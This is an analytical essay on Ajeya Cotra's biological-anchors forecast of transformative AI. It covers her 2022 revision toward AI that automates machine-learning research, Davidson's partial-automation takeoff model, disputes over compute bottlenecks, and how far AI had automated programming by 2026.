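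Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, modelled what AI might do to the economy by 2030. In their modest scenario, it adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. In their extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work and growth reaches 15 percent a year, which they call transformative. At that rate, the economy would double about every five years, half as fast as Cotra's definition of TAI requires.

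## How the 2022 update lowered the bar

In 2022, two years after finishing most of the work on her report, Cotra moved her median date for TAI from about 2050 to about 2040. She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first was that she had lowered her requirements for a transformative model. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she was inclined to think a model would only need to automate most of the tasks in machine-learning research and engineering, which would speed up AI progress manyfold.

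### From ten years of work to one

In Cotra's earlier picture, AI automates science, which is like adding a huge number of scientists, and technological progress then becomes self-reinforcing. The 2022 update adds an earlier feedback loop, in which AI automates AI research and AI systems improve rapidly. The improved systems then automate science and much else.

In her example, researchers need ten more years to work out how to train an AI scientist. If they suddenly get AI systems that can do AI development and make the field progress ten times as fast, they need about one year instead. These systems therefore matter almost as much as the AI scientist, and they should arrive earlier because one field ought to be easier to automate than all of them.

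The example assumes that the whole field speeds up tenfold, which requires more than AI doing the researchers' thinking ten times as fast. If researchers spend half of those ten years waiting for experiments that AI can't shorten, speeding up the other half tenfold still leaves five and a half years.

The new bar also changes which event the forecast predicts. A model that only does machine-learning research would not make the economy grow ten times faster, but it would speed up the development of systems that could. Cotra thought those systems would follow soon enough that the difference between the two events would matter little.

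### A smaller model and a shorter horizon

Cotra expected a model for one field to be appreciably smaller than a model for all of them. She also thought AI development was unusually easy to learn from short-horizon training, partly because there is so much data. Developers can use public code, companies' private code, recordings of engineers' keystrokes, and exercises generated by slightly smaller models. She argued that most of the reasoning behind a program is also visible in the program, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation behind it. Models can also make progress by brute force, testing many small changes to a network's design or training algorithm, because the options are more clear-cut than in other sciences.

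This affected Cotra's view of meta-learning, which had been her main reason for expecting long horizons. She had seen little evidence since 2020 that meta-learning took less compute than she thought, or that ordinary training could match human efficiency without it. Language models could pick up a translation task from two examples, but any bilingual person could do the same almost immediately. Some people cited EfficientZero, a system that spent a couple of hours learning each video game. Cotra replied that it had used those hours to learn how the game's world behaves, which a person grasps in perhaps 15 to 60 seconds.

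In the 2022 update, Cotra no longer assumed that the first transformative models would need to learn efficiently. She thought coding models could speed up AI research enormously even if they learned slowly, trained on short horizons, and stuck to work that resembled their training data. Efficient learners would probably come after that.

The 2020 formula, in which training computation grows in proportion to the horizon and to the number of parameters to the power 1.8, gives a sense of how much this might save. Suppose, with round numbers that are not Cotra's, that the new model needs a tenth of the parameters and a thousandth of the horizon. The saving is then:

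10^1.8 × 1,000 ≈ 63 × 1,000 = 63,000

If algorithms, chip prices and spending followed Cotra's 2020 trends, a developer could afford this model about twelve years earlier. The shorter horizon accounts for nearly eight of those years. Her median would move less, because she had already given short horizons 20 percent of the weight.

### The new dates and the other reasons for them

| | 2020 | 2022 |
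|---|---|---|
| Chance of TAI by 2030 | not stated | about 15% |
| Chance by 2036 | about 15% | about 35% |
| Median | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| Chance by 2050 | about 50% | about 60% |

Cotra's odds of TAI arriving by 2036 roughly tripled in the 2022 update. She took this to imply that what she had seen and worked out since 2020 was three times as likely if TAI arrives by then as if it doesn't.

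A commenter found the later figures odd because they imply a chance of TAI of nearly 4 percent a year in the late 2030s but only 1 percent a year in the 2040s. Cotra conceded that the numbers might shift with more thought, but defended the general pattern. She argued that spending on training was rising quickly from a low base, and that developers would find it hard to keep increasing it at that rate if it hadn't produced TAI by the 2040s or 2050s.

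The lower bar can't take credit for the whole ten-year shift, because Cotra had several other reasons:

- **Language models as a guide to cost.** She gave explicit weight to a "GPT-N" anchor, on which training takes about as much computation as scaling up a language model to roughly brain size. Its horizon is about one second, compared with an average of 32 seconds for her short-horizon anchor.
- **Feedback from investment.** Profitable AI products would attract more money for research on chips and algorithms, and AI systems would do some of that research themselves.
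- **Cheaper hardware.** She had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Three corrections, of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5 times, multiplied to nearly ten. On her trends, that alone is worth about two and a half years.
- **Continued progress.** Deep learning had kept improving with scale, and some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters predicted.

Two developments pushed the other way. First, companies had been slower than Cotra expected to turn language models into useful products, such as assistants that write emails or do simple shopping. Second, DeepMind's Chinchilla research found that training data should grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters, whereas Cotra had assumed it should grow with the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8.

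Commenters were puzzled that Chinchilla could lengthen a forecast, since it had shown developers how to train better models for the same money. The forecast lengthened because Cotra had fixed the model's size by comparing it with the brain, and a model of fixed size costs more to train when it needs more data. The same discovery makes training cheaper for a developer who wants a given level of performance from a model of any size. This is a weakness of using one brain-sized model as the target, whether or not combined systems produce transformative AI first.

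### How much of the objection the update accepts

Cotra credited the lower bar to discussions with Carl Shulman, Paul Christiano and others. She did not give combined systems as a reason for it, and she still wrote about "the first transformative models". But she no longer required the model to be so broad, because a model that specializes in improving AI would be enough. This brings her view much closer to the version of the objection that relies on narrower models. It also requires only one specialist, so the same basic skills don't have to be taught to ten.

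She said less about scaffolding. In a footnote, she wrote that TAI would quite likely resemble AlphaGo, which searches through possible moves, or RETRO, a language model that retrieves text from a database. She meant that people might not call such systems pure deep learning, and she did not use the point to argue for a lower estimate.

The feedback from investment comes closer to the objection, because in it weaker systems do part of the research before any transformative model exists. Another commenter suggested that the ability to automate AI development sounded like a "deep core of intelligence" that would appear suddenly. Cotra disagreed, replying that coding models already helped machine-learning researchers a little and that later models would take over more and more complex parts of the job, perhaps quite rapidly. In this account, people and a series of imperfect programs share the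 work for years, which is much more like a combined system than the 2020 picture of one model released into an unchanged economy.

Cotra still assumes a single model when she estimates the computation, because she starts from the size and horizon length of one network. If several coding agents, automated tests and human supervisors can together make research many times faster, requiring one model to do most of the work alone still sets the bar too high.

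### Could automated research go that fast?

The most direct challenge to the new bar is that labour may not be what limits AI research. A commenter argued that computation is a serious constraint even in many small experiments, and more so at the largest scales. The commenter cited the benchmarks that Cotra had found surprising. Minerva, which Google built by further training an existing 540-billion-parameter model, held the record on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Chinchilla held the record on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Both models combined fairly simple techniques with enormous amounts of computation. The commenter allowed that human labour did hold back chip design and the algorithms for very large training runs, but said these are specialised fields in which companies keep much of the useful data private.

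Researchers at AI companies have since expressed a similar worry. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five of them to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast as a person, a 900-fold increase in research labour. The main conclusion was that computation for experiments would probably still be a bottleneck. Five people are a small sample, but they do this kind of research. A tenfold speed-up from 900 times the labour would still satisfy Cotra's example.

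An exchange under *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* shows why history doesn't settle this. One participant pointed out that the computation used in machine-learning research had grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since 2012, and argued that it would be a strange coincidence if labour and computation had stayed in balance throughout, with neither of much use without more of the other. The reply was that the number of experiments near the largest current scale, which had not grown in the same way, may be what matters. If researchers could never have used more computation than they did in 2012, extra computation might have stopped helping long ago.

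Another commenter on Cotra's update doubted that brute-force search would improve algorithms enough. The commenter thought that small changes to architectures and training algorithms might produce useful gains without making training ten times more efficient, and that inventing a far more efficient way of learning looked much less like a search through clear-cut options. Human researchers have since improved algorithms that much without any change of paradigm. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Crox reported, a tenfold improvement takes a little over two years. That doesn't show that an automated search could find the same improvements or a new way of learning.

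The second half is still in dispute. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* defends Cotra's order of events, in which AI research is automated before other jobs. On this view, current algorithms would need a huge amount of data to automate every job, but automated researchers could invent an algorithm that learns from as little data as a person does. Collecting the data for the rest of the economy could then take only months.

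Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, finds this very implausible. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he asks how an automated researcher that can't learn as well as a child would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. He also notes that AI companies train models directly on skills such as making a consultant's slides, which would be unnecessary if they expected to automate their best researchers soon and let the results generalise. This second argument is weaker, because companies have reason to train a model on slides if customers will pay for it this year, whatever they expect to happen later. But if the first is right, and inventing an efficient learner requires efficient learning, Cotra's shortcut fails and the forecast must again assume long horizons.

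### Davidson's model of partial automation

Cotra's update described the feedback from investment but didn't calculate it. Davidson (2023) did so in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them.

His model combines Cotra's framework with economists' models of automation. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes it as an endogenous growth model, in which research and investment determine the rate of progress, whereas Cotra had extended past trends. As AI automates more tasks, it attracts more money and contributes more to research on chips and algorithms, which allows it to automate still more tasks.

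The important number is the gap between the computation needed to train AI that can do 20 percent of tasks and AI that can do all of them. By default, the model puts full automation at 10^36 FLOP and the gap at a factor of 10,000, so AI could do 20 percent of tasks at 10^32 FLOP. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports Davidson's prediction that crossing the gap would take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. To cross it in three years, effective computation would have to grow more than twentyfold a year on average. On the trends in Cotra's 2020 report, crossing it would take about ten years.

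This goes further towards meeting the objection than Cotra's own update. In the model, weaker systems do real work before full automation and bring it closer. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a post on the main lessons of the research, also explicitly allows the AI at the end to be one system or many working together. But the model still needs a figure for the computation required to train AI at each level, and it uses Cotra's framework to get it. It therefore leaves open whether many systems would need less training computation than one. The default requirement is also disputed. One user of the model preferred 3 × 10^29 FLOP, which is more than three million times lower and close to what Crox's growth rates imply for 2026, along with only a hundredfold gap.

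According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Davidson's additions moved the median from 2053 to 2043. This shift is about as large as Cotra's in 2022 but comes from feedback alone, so partial automation can matter a lot even when the final target stays the same.

### The error that the update left in place

Correcting the growth rates, as Crox did, has a larger effect than either revision, because an error in the growth rate compounds every year, whereas lowering the bar reduces the requirement only once. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over six years, that difference amounts to a factor of about 700.

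Most of this error came from the forecast of algorithmic progress. Cotra had relied mainly on a 2020 study that compared six image-recognition models with AlexNet, a network from 2012. By 2019, researchers could match AlexNet with 44 times less computation, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model because nobody could yet measure progress on it directly. She said she had spent less time on this part of her forecast than on any other. Later research found that the measured pace can differ by a factor of ten between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and tasks at the frontier.

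Cotra's 2022 update moved the date in the right direction but did not correct the largest error, the estimate of algorithmic progress. A commenter asked her at the time whether she still assumed that efficiency doubled every two and a half years, since newer data suggested it doubled every year. Her discussion of feedback implied faster progress in future, but a commenter on Astral Codex Ten later noted that none of her updates simply raised the figure for algorithmic progress.

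The retrospective also argues that the choice of horizon hardly matters, because removing every anchor except the medium-horizon one barely changes the result. That test has limited bearing on the lower bar, since the medium anchor lies near the middle of the distribution and using it alone should leave the answer about the same. Moving from the medium horizon to the short one still cuts the compute needed per data point by a factor of about 1,000, equivalent to nearly three years of growth even at the faster rate.

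### How far AI has automated AI research

Programming is the part of the job that AI has taken over fastest. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) cites METR's measure of the longest tasks that AI completes with 50 percent reliability. The length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours early in 2026. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes that AI now automates a major component of AI research and development and speeds up the people doing the rest. AI programming is already a combined system, since engineers increasingly have AI write the tests and check the code too.

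The pace surprised Cotra again. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she recalled forecasting a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours early that year. She did not take that figure literally, because METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long they would take a person.

AI can be good at programming and still be some way from automating AI research. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take people years or even decades, provided the results were easy to check and the tasks required little originality. The same post put the chance of AI fully automating AI research and development by the end of 2028 at just under 30 percent, up from about 15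 percent. A summary of the post's forecasts, *ESNI Tasks Unlock AI's Iterative Superpowers*, lists early 2030 as Cotra's date for "AI research parity", roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. This date is second-hand and the milestone falls short of TAI, but it is a decade earlier than her 2022 median for TAI.

AI's progress in programming may be speeding up. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra noted that the length of the software tasks AI can complete had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, and that the recent pace might be faster. Clark's figures show another doubling, from 6 hours to 12, by early 2026. Cotra's feedback loop would produce faster doubling, but so would a few good ideas from human researchers or a large increase in computation. Task lengths alone aren't enough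 to distinguish these causes.
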